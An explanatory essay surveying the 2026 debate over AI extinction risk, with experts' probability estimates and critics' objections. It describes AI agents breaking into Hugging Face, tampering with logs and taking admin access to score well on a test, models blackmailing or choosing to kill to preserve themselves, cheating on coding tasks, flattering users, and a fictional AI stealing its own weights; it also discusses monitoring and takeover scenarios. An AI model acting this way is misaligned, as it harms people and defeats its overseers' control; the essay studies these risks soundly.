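This number doesn't come from a calculation. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that it isn't based on science or research, and that a forecast isn't scientific just because a scientist makes it. Hinton replied, according to the Bengali-language news outlet Ajker Patrika, that he isn't forecasting a particular event. He said that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and that he uses a number to convey that the danger is serious, even though nobody knows exactly how serious.

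Hinton's optimism depends on developers making AI systems that really care about people, perhaps as a mother cares about her child. In October 2026 he said humanity would be "toast" otherwise. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for making such systems. Hinton and Yudkowsky therefore agree that AI must be made to care about people, but differ over how likely people are to succeed.

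Bengio signed the same extinction statement as Hinton, which names no probability.

Christiano has given the most detailed recent figures. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on September 9, 2026, he estimated the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He added that most people could die if it happened. He wrote that the numbers are his subjective beliefs and do not come from a model.

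Two months later he sounded more alarmed. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (BetaKit, 2026) reports that he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures, three talks held in Toronto from November 9 to 11. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and that people can no longer stop them. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". This second claim covers the rest of their lives, and it could be true even if the chance of dying that way were far below 100 per cent, because AI would only have to be a more likely cause of death than cancer or heart disease.

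Another remark, by Christiano, is easy to misread because it is conditional. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) opens by presenting a coin toss as perhaps the best odds of averting a takeover over the next year or so. It then quotes Christiano as saying the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects the chance to be much lower because they won't go that fast, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

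His latest figure comes from a podcast published on November 16, in which he said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. In an older interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he described his timelines for very powerful AI as "relatively modest", with a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2040.

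Christiano's estimate for the coming year more than doubled between September and November, but it is still far from the certainty of "everyone dies". It is also for takeover, which some or all people might survive, while Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is for extinction itself. Hinton found Christiano's shorter timescale terrifying and said he would pass the warning on to government leaders that Friday, when he attended an EU leaders' meeting in Dublin. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) covered the meeting. He also said there was still time to act.

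### Whether a hostile AI would win

People who doubt that extinction is certain usually question particular steps in the argument. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) argues that the book it reviews doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

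On the second question, Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, an AI called Sable hides its intentions, steals a copy of its own weights and starts a pandemic. Each success depends on somebody's carelessness. Better security at the company could stop the theft, and better security at biological laboratories could stop the pandemic. Cheap language models could check Sable's memory and messages for signs of plotting. By the time a superintelligence exists, there might be billions of other capable AI agents to oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, so the machines could cooperate with one another and leave people out.

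Kelsey Piper, who reviewed the book for The Argument, thinks the book is right about this step. She draws on parenthood to argue that small children who try to deceive their parents don't know which details will give them away, and she expects human plans to trap a superintelligence to work about as well. Even if security experts designed a perfect prison, she doubts that anyone would follow the plan, since people already run whatever code an AI gives them without checking it.

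Piper instead questions a premise that the book hardly argues for, which is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own. She thinks most people who disagree intelligently with the book imagine a much better version of ChatGPT. She expects the current projects to produce systems that are superhuman in some respects but well short of superhuman in general. But she doesn't find this very reassuring, because companies are also trying to build agents that act independently, and some say they are aiming for superintelligence.

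### Time to correct mistakes

Fast takeoff is the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier complains that the book gives the idea two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. She thinks the claim that humanity gets only one try depends on fast takeoff. If each generation of AI resembles the one before, researchers can learn from failures that don't kill everyone. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and Einstein, but Collier points out that it has already spent plenty of time there.

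Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. He and Soares say that an AI that researchers can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Kraus answers that they never explain why the two kinds of AI should be so sharply divided.

Slow progress would give researchers more chances to find out what goes wrong, which should lower the risk. But at some stage people would still give real power to a system they had tested only without that power. Gradual progress would make that step smaller but not remove it, which is a good reason to doubt a risk estimate of 99 per cent but not to expect safety.

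Time would also let the public react. Kraus finds it implausible that Sable's makers would do no real safety testing, or that nobody would suspect an AI of causing the pandemic. Other critics expect an AI to attempt something terrible and fail before any AI succeeds in taking over. They think governments would then shut the technology down, much as some turned against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clumsy enough to fail would be much weaker than a superintelligence, so governments might respond to the wrong danger. They add that Covid did not lead to stricter rules for laboratories.

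The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of these expectations. Besides breaking into the company's systems, OpenAI's agents tampered with logs and gained administrator access to the OpenAI system that ran their test. People discovered the attack, the harm was small, and OpenAI paused some training, which fits what the critics expected, but no general halt followed.

Evidence about the speed of AI progress has also weakened the critics' case since Collier wrote that progress was fast but fairly predictable. In Toronto, Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems did fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably a year earlier and now do about 40 per cent, as Infobae reports. In September he put the chance that AI research would keep accelerating at one in two, and by November at about two in three, though he warned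 that the data were weak. If he is right, people may have less time to learn from each generation of AI systems than Collier assumed.

### Alignment that works well enough

Developers can test an AI and start again, which weakens the analogy with evolution. Kraus adds that developers have to sell useful products and obey the law. Natural selection rewarded only having descendants, not caring about having them, whereas developers can reward good intentions more directly, at least as far as behavior reveals them. They can also punish any attempt to harm people especially heavily. An AI trained this way might have many faults without being willing to kill.

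Collier adds that developers train AI on human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. When chatbots have harmed people, the reasons have been easy to understand. They flatter users, for example, because flattery keeps people using the product. Companies have also corrected some failures. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot, calling itself Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage. By 2025, very few of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users encountered such open hostility from it.

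Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could behave well in training while having any of many different goals. An AI trained to paint a barn red might only like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors. Piper was unsure before she read the book and was still unpersuaded by either side afterwards. She says training does make some behavior completely reliable, such as giving the right answer to two plus two, but nobody knows whether sparing humanity is like that or like the many things training gets wrong.

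Collier also objects to the reasoning behind the book's conclusion. The book treats the fact that developers grow AI systems as a reason to expect alien goals. Yet Yudkowsky already expected alien goals in 2006, when he thought programmers would write AI by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself. If that is still the real reason, the book's account of modern training supports the conclusion less than it seems to. This doesn't show that the conclusion is false, since two different arguments can support the same conclusion, but each needs its own defence.

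The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to argue that alignment will come by default. Christiano wrote that developers train agents to maximize reward, and that researchers had long thought this might lead agents to seek power and cover their tracks. He took the recent incidents as evidence that the problem is real. The agents were trying to get a good score. That goal is as easy to understand as Collier would predict, but it was enough to lead them to break into another company.

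### Getting AI to help

Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that people could use AI to speed up alignment research. Each generation of AI could help make the next one safe, provided it is clever enough to be useful and reliable enough not to sabotage the work.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any such generation will exist. They accept that AI could help researchers see what is happening inside a model, but say that seeing a problem is different from fixing it. They argue that an AI able to discover how to align a superintelligence "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". They also think people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. As evidence, Yudkowsky has pointed out that people can't tell whether he or Christiano is right.

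That comparison is weak, because he and Christiano disagree largely about the future, and a method can be easier to check than a forecast. An AI might propose a technique that researchers could understand and test even though they would never have thought of it. Kraus concludes only that it is hard to rule out an AI that is both useful and safe enough for this work, but that is enough to cast doubt on the view that disaster is certain.

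Christiano is less hopeful than this argument might suggest. He expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to review one another, even though these systems can conceal what they are doing. According to Antena 3, he said in Toronto that nobody had yet shown that weaker models can effectively oversee stronger ones. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he puts his own center's chance of success closer to 10 per cent than 50.

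### Multiplying the steps

Each of these doubts may be modest, but together they can greatly lower the probability of extinction if it requires every step to go wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them happen is the product of their separate chances. Five steps that are each 95 per cent likely have a 77 per cent chance of all happening. That chance falls to 33 per cent if each step is 80 per cent likely, and to 3 per cent if each is 50 per cent likely.

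One reviewer of the book applied this method to the danger from misaligned AI:

| What has to happen | Chance, if everything above it happens | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% | 27% |
| More advanced alignment methods fail too | 30% | 8.1% |
| No near-disaster leads people to shut AI down | 40% | 3.2% |
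| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

The final 2.6 per cent covers permanent rule by machines as well as extinction, so on these estimates the chance that everyone dies is even lower.

The usual objection is that the steps are not independent. In principle the table allows for this, because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but in practice it is hard to apply that assumption fully. If ordinary training has failed to align a superintelligence, alignment is hard, and more advanced methods are also more likely to fail. Raising the estimate that they fail from 30 to 70 per cent brings the total to 6 per cent. If such an AI is also good at hiding, people may never see a near-disaster. Doubling the fourth estimate to 80 per cent then brings the total to 12 per cent.

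Uncertainty about how hard the whole problem is has a similar effect. Suppose there is an even chance that each of five steps is 95 per cent likely or that each is 50 per cent likely. The chance of all five happening is 77 per cent in the first case and 3 per cent in the second, which averages to 40 per cent. Treating the steps as independent halves that estimate to 20 per cent, because it uses the average likelihood of 72.5 per cent for each step.

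Another objection is that AI may be able to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in several ways. The reviewer puts the chance that it does so other than through misalignment at about 8 per cent, three times the figure for misaligned AI. Several companies may also build superintelligences, and one failure could be enough to cause either outcome. Ten systems that each carried an independent 2.6 per cent risk would together carry a risk of 23 per cent. The combined risk would be lower if they all used the same methods, since they would then tend to succeed or fail together.

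The same method can also make the risk look large. If survival requires five things to go right and each is 80 per cent likely, humanity's chance of surviving is 33 per cent. The result depends on whether one lists the steps to disaster or the steps to safety, so multiplication alone cannot show that the risk is small. But a forecast of near-certain extinction still requires either near-certainty at every step to disaster or a strong reason to think the steps would happen together.

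### What a 10 per cent risk would justify

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. A 10 per cent chance that all of them die amounts to an expected 830 million deaths, and reducing that risk by one percentage point would save an expected 83 million lives. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even if superintelligence would end all death the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would save more lives on average than it lost if the delay cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9. This calculation counts only people now alive and assumes the 10 per cent estimate is correct.

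By the same reasoning, a policy that removed five percentage points of extinction risk but added six of its own would make things worse.

Even so, people who reject the claim that "everyone dies" often want much of what its proponents want. Kraus thinks that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Hinton wants developers to satisfy an independent regulator before they release advanced models, as drug companies must. Constantin reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If they later slowed down for safety, a rival with the stolen methods could race ahead. Christiano thinks fixing the security could take six to twelve months.

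Piper goes furthest. She would forbid any company to build superintelligence and seek the same commitment from other countries, because in her view the companies are gambling with other people's lives. But she doubts that the world will agree to a complete ban without proof that superintelligence is possible, close and uncontrollable.

The probability matters more in deciding what else is worth doing. If extinction is nearly certain under methods like today's, safety work inside the companies achieves little and may make a doomed project look respectable. If the chance is 10 or 20 per cent, the same work could save a great many lives. Wilkins asks why researchers who hold Christiano's views don't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". Christiano joined the board because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion".

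## The view that extinction is implausible

Other critics think that even a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of extinction is far too high, though few call extinction impossible. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that he couldn't rule it out, but that he considers it about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow and deciding to wipe people out. In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, and concluded that such threats "cannot be ruled out". According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), one of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, nevertheless describes forecasts of extinction as prophecies, because they all depend on assumptions that nobody can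 test.

A critic who calls extinction implausible may mean that it will never happen, that it won't happen soon, or that an AI disaster would leave survivors. Each claim needs its own evidence. Slow progress in AI would support the claim that extinction won't happen soon, but not that it will never happen. Proof that some people would survive any attack would refute the claim that everyone would die, but machines might still rule the survivors.

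### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has doubted extinction scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged him to a public debate. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at about 20 per cent. He also co-wrote "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario with one ending in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate because he saw it as a spectator sport, and gave his arguments in writing. Alexander soon answered on his blog.

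Pinker first argues that people who expect extinction misunderstand intelligence. He says they treat it as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment, however clever it is.

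Alexander replied that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that the same methods will produce GPT-7 and its successors, and that at some point the machines will surpass people. He accepts that present AI is much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but if every ability keeps improving, even the weakest will eventually pass the human level.

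He also cites evidence that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. For AI, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on tests from grammar to software engineering. Alexander compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human, even though a cruise ship is, on the grounds that size has many dimensions and a snake, for example, is long but thin.

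Alexander's predictions have held up better so far. In 2022 he, Pinker, Gary Marcus and others argued by email about GPT-3. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders, and Alexander by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that it couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and they did. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. He now admits that he underestimated language models, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter.

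This evidence is limited because developers usually give a new model more computation and more data at once, so its scores on different tests would rise together whatever intelligence is. A factor that describes existing models also can't show how far models will surpass people. Alexander expects improvement to level off eventually, and argues only that nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just below the human level. That is enough to answer the objection that "smarter than humans" makes no sense, but it doesn't settle how much the need to run experiments would slow a superintelligence down.

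### Intelligence and the desire for power

Pinker also thinks the scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In 2022 he mocked the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination" (quoted in a comment on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*). Humans have both intelligence and ambition because they evolved in competition, but in his view engineers need not combine the two. He also objects to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips. He says the scenario assumes that a brilliant machine would pursue one goal with insane single-mindedness, and he calls most such scenarios "preposterous".

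Readers of the 2022 exchange complained that Pinker had missed the argument, because an AI might seek power as a means to some other goal without wanting it for its own sake. Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that people who fear extinction have long said that AI could cause it without malice. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't assume a single goal, since they imagine an AI with thousands or millions of preferences. Pinker's objection works against the paperclip story but is much weaker against their book. He could still ask the harder question of why an AI that people built to write code or answer questions would have any aim that lasts beyond the task.

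Both sides can find support in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them because it helped with a test, which is how instrumental goals are supposed to work. But as far as anyone knows, they had no goal beyond the test. The Los Angeles Times columnist argues that the AI systems in such episodes remain under the control of their handlers, who encouraged the behavior and then stopped paying attention. OpenAI could still switch its agents off, but according to Singal, it noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it, and so had no reason to switch them off before then.

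Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously. He thinks careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control, would prevent these harms, and that talk of doom does nothing to prevent them. Alexander also wants better safety research, along with an international agreement to slow AI down, so the two are closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. Pinker concedes that he did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. This weakens his case, because safety engineering protects people only if companies do it.

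In November, Pinker (2026) pointed out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that 2027, which the "AI 2027" authors had called the most likely year, was only about six weeks away. However, the killing in the scenario happens in mid-2030, and the authors' median estimates were somewhat later than 2027. An uneventful 2027 would be evidence against their forecast of AI progress, but poor evidence about what a superintelligence would do once it existed.

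### Whether any evidence could refute the argument

In *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Pinker complained that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made a similar complaint in much more detail in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and analogies and makes no prediction that could turn out false. They ask for a theory of training that makes testable claims about existing AI, rather than evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

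Barnett and colleagues write that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, often after giving it new tools, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behavior is weak evidence of friendly goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. That is possible, they say, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

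The comparison is unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect. We trust the coworker partly because we have long experience of how people with cookies behave, including people who could easily get away with murder, but we have no such experience of machines that could take over.

MIRI's online supplement does cite evidence. It lists six kinds of observation that Yudkowsky and Soares say fit their theory that AIs have "alien drives":

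- Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, blackmailed, schemed and wrote computer worms.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
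- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is human behavior, since people cheat, flatter and blackmail, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behavior is rare in both AI and people.

A critic who signs as S.K. reposted the essay on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, with objections between its paragraphs. S.K. thinks some AI behavior really is alien. GPT-4o, for instance, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it online. Grok's outburst apparently followed an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if the evidence supported them, and such an instruction would not turn an ordinary person into a Nazi. S.K. adds that human drives would not be very reassuring, since Germans with ordinary human drives committed genocide. Another commenter, on the Effective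 Altruism Forum, thinks the word "alien" is a distraction because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

The six observations fit both descriptions because "alien" and "human" are vague. Survival depends on whether an AI would spare people once it had the power to wipe them out, and none of these models had that power.

Defenders of the argument do make predictions. They predict that training teaches models to pursue stand-ins for the intended goal, so models will keep flattering and cheating wherever that earns reward. This has held up well, but Barnett and colleagues expect it too, and list flattery and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) among the most plausible future risks. Long before the Mechanize essay, defenders also predicted that capable agents would seek access and hide what they had done when it helped them. The Hugging Face attack,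 eight months after the essay, is their best predictive success, although it was also a case of reward hacking.

S.K.'s third prediction is that no AI will try to take over while it still depends on people, because it would gain nothing. This explains why nobody has caught one trying, but it also means that years of good behavior can't count against the theory, so the charge of unfalsifiability is fair on this point. It would be less fair if researchers learned to read a model's goals from its weights, because they could then check whether training had produced the intended goals. The opposite claim, that methods that work on weak systems will work on much stronger ones, is equally untested.

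Barnett and colleagues also criticize the analogy with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so they think it resembles learning within a lifetime. They argue that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. S.K. answers that people who grow up where everyone condemns extramarital sex still have it. Both claims can be true, because people often break rules they believe in, but a superintelligence's conduct would matter rather than its beliefs.

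Finally, they share Kraus's doubt that a sharp line divides AI that people can safely test from AI that could kill everyone. Microsoft is in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, during which people can find problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This is a good reason to expect warnings. But Microsoft consists of people, most of whom would refuse to help wipe out humanity, so its harmlessness doesn't show that an equally powerful AI would be harmless.

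### Control without superior intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different kind of objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions adapted.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors but are far more powerful because of their tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people should concentrate on limiting the power of AI systems, which doesn't require out-thinking them. Engineers can give a system only the permissions it needs, monitor and audit it, and install cut-offs that stop it automatically. A bank controls its traders in much the same way, and its auditors don't have to be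 cleverer than the traders.

The other main claim in "AI as Normal Technology" is that AI will spread slowly. A laboratory can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build useful products, and customers have to reorganize their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. An AI will have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone lets it run something important, and one that interprets its instructions disastrously should fail in those earlier jobs. The delay would also give people time to build defences.

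Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI that understands its situation would deliberately pass those early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that researchers can study and defend against. Neither side can prove its case with present systems, but the objection shows that an AI cleverer than us wouldn't automatically be beyond our control.

The events of 2026 count against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. AI adoption has been fast in at least one occupation. Singal reports that a large and growing share of programmers now mostly supervise AI agents. Frontier labs also use their own systems before anyone else does, so slow adoption in hospitals or factories would not delay an accident inside a lab. The Hugging Face attack began in an environment that was supposed to keep the agents isolated from one another. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls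 such as isolation and monitoring, but both failed at one of the richest AI companies in the world.

They could reply that this was an ordinary security failure that ordinary measures could fix. They may be right, since better controls might have stopped the attack. But the attack also shows that a company can have every reason to use good controls and still not use them. Their doubts about whether anyone can estimate the probability of extinction are a separate matter.

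### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta before he left to start his own company. He argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, however large they become. They learn mostly from text, which leaves out much of what a small child learns by seeing and handling things. He also thinks they lack the model of the physical world they would need to predict the results of their actions and plan ahead.

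LeCun has also given a mathematical argument. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, and that these errors are independent. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is 37 per cent for an answer of 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for one of 10,000 tokens. By this reasoning, long tasks should be nearly impossible.

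The weak point of this argument is the word "irretrievably". Newer models write out long chains of reasoning and often correct their own mistakes, so an early error need not ruin the result. If errors built up as the formula assumes, the models' rapid improvement on ten-hour freelance jobs, which Christiano cited, would be very surprising.

The most spectacular results are less certain. Alexander counts the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as solved by an internal OpenAI model, but the proof was still unverified in October. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. That proof was also unverified when Common Dreams reported the claim in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI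 officer, responded to the claim with a forecast that "superintelligence is arriving".

None of this tests LeCun's claim about the physical world, since software and mathematics don't require seeing or handling objects. He could also say that the systems of 2026 are no longer pure language models, because developers have added reinforcement learning, tools and cooperating agents. That would defend his claim about language models but make it much less reassuring, because people who fear extinction are worried about whatever the companies build, whether or not it counts as a language model.

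LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by a route other than language models, and he is trying to build them. He thinks designers will be able to give such machines goals and safeguards that they cannot ignore. If he is right, the danger is small because alignment is feasible, whatever the limits of language models. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to do this, so the dispute is again about alignment.

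### Marcus on the date and the death toll

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. After Coxon appeared on television with Anderson Cooper, Marcus (2026) told viewers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that they needn't worry about that particular scenario.

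Marcus thinks Coxon is probably a good witness to what people at the labs believe, but he doesn't think their technical expertise qualifies them to predict how the wider world would respond. He doesn't think machines are trying to take over, or that they will any time soon. He also doesn't think they are superintelligent yet, though he says they presumably will be eventually.

Marcus also argues that even if a superintelligence wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every last person. He says he has never seen anyone do this with "nuance and sophistication". He thinks people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

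Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can predict the moves of a much stronger player. This answers a demand for the exact plan, but Marcus can still reasonably ask why defeat would mean extinction. Unlike a loss at chess, which is one definite outcome, losing a war to machines could end in surrender, a stalemate or scattered survivors. Their argument therefore also depends on their claims that an AI would use up what people depend on or remove people as possible rivals. The physical obstacles to killing everyone also bear on those claims.

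Marcus has held much the same view since 2023, when he signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He worried then that someone might use AI to manipulate markets, the victims might blame Russia, and the quarrel might escalate to nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he said in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he predicted AI would lead to deaths and said the companies' self-regulation was not enough.

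Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, drew on Marcus to argue that people should pay more attention to disasters short of extinction. Its example was a rogue AI taking over the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid and locking everyone else out. People would probably regain control, but many could suffer first. The site also called extinction an unhelpful way to think about AI, even if extinction is "a very real risk".

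If some people survived, "everyone dies" would be false, but the case for government action would change less, since the prospect of a nuclear war that killed a billion people would also justify strict precautions. The date matters more for policy, because a later superintelligence would leave more time to learn how to control it. But Yudkowsky and Soares never gave a date, so they could be right about what happens when superintelligence arrives even if Marcus is right about 2030.

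## The charge that extinction warnings are hype

Pinker, LeCun and Marcus argue about whether AI will kill everyone. Other critics, many of them journalists or scholars who study technology and society, ask who gains when AI companies and their staff say that it might. They think such warnings exaggerate AI's power in a way that helps the people who build it.

The charge starts from the fact that AI companies keep building the technology they warn about. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick white paper warning that its F-150 pickup trucks might suddenly burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He thinks some frontier labs have talked this way for years, and he calls it "doom trolling". When AI executives signed the extinction statement in May 2023, PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop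 the AI industry* asked why they didn't just stop if they meant it.

The companies usually answer that someone less careful would then build the technology first. The critics reply that the warning does a company little harm and benefits it considerably. They have four benefits in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

| Version of the charge | How the warning helps | Evidence that would support it |
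|---|---|---|
| Marketing | It makes AI look powerful enough to be worth buying and funding | Customers or investors who pay more because of the warnings |
| Distraction | It draws attention away from harm that AI does now | Less coverage, money or legislation for present harms when talk of extinction rises |
| Capture of regulation | It gets the companies a hand in writing the rules | Lobbying records, and the details of the laws that companies support |
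| Self-regard and ideology | It makes the builders look like the people who hold the world's fate in their hands | What the builders believe, who funds them and whom reporters treat as experts |

A company might attract investors by frightening people and still lose every argument over regulation, so proof of one version wouldn't prove the others.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour's Jacobin essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes this definition. If a company claims that its technology will change everything, a critic who accepts the claim and adds that the change will be terrible helps the company sell it. The critic has spread the company's main message, that the technology is enormously powerful, without checking whether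 it is true.

Alarm about social media is an earlier example. Around 2019 many people blamed Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 victory on Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had used Facebook data to target voters. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein's point that this alarm "supports Facebook's sales pitch". Companies would presumably be more willing to advertise on Facebook if they believed its advertisements could swing a referendum.

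Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied Vinsel's idea to AI. By September 2026, many people on the left were calling extinction warnings hype, according to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which takes the danger seriously.

When Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that the fears inside the labs were "not a marketing stunt". That doesn't answer the charge of criti-hype, which doesn't depend on motive. Sincere warnings can also help sell AI, and may be more convincing than cynical ones. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, as does the science writer Philip Ball (2026) in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in the magazine Undark that most of the people who signed the May 2023 statement were probably worried about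 extinction. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff said, "They mean well. Most of them." Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* suggests that people with other aims are exploiting those who sincerely expect doom.

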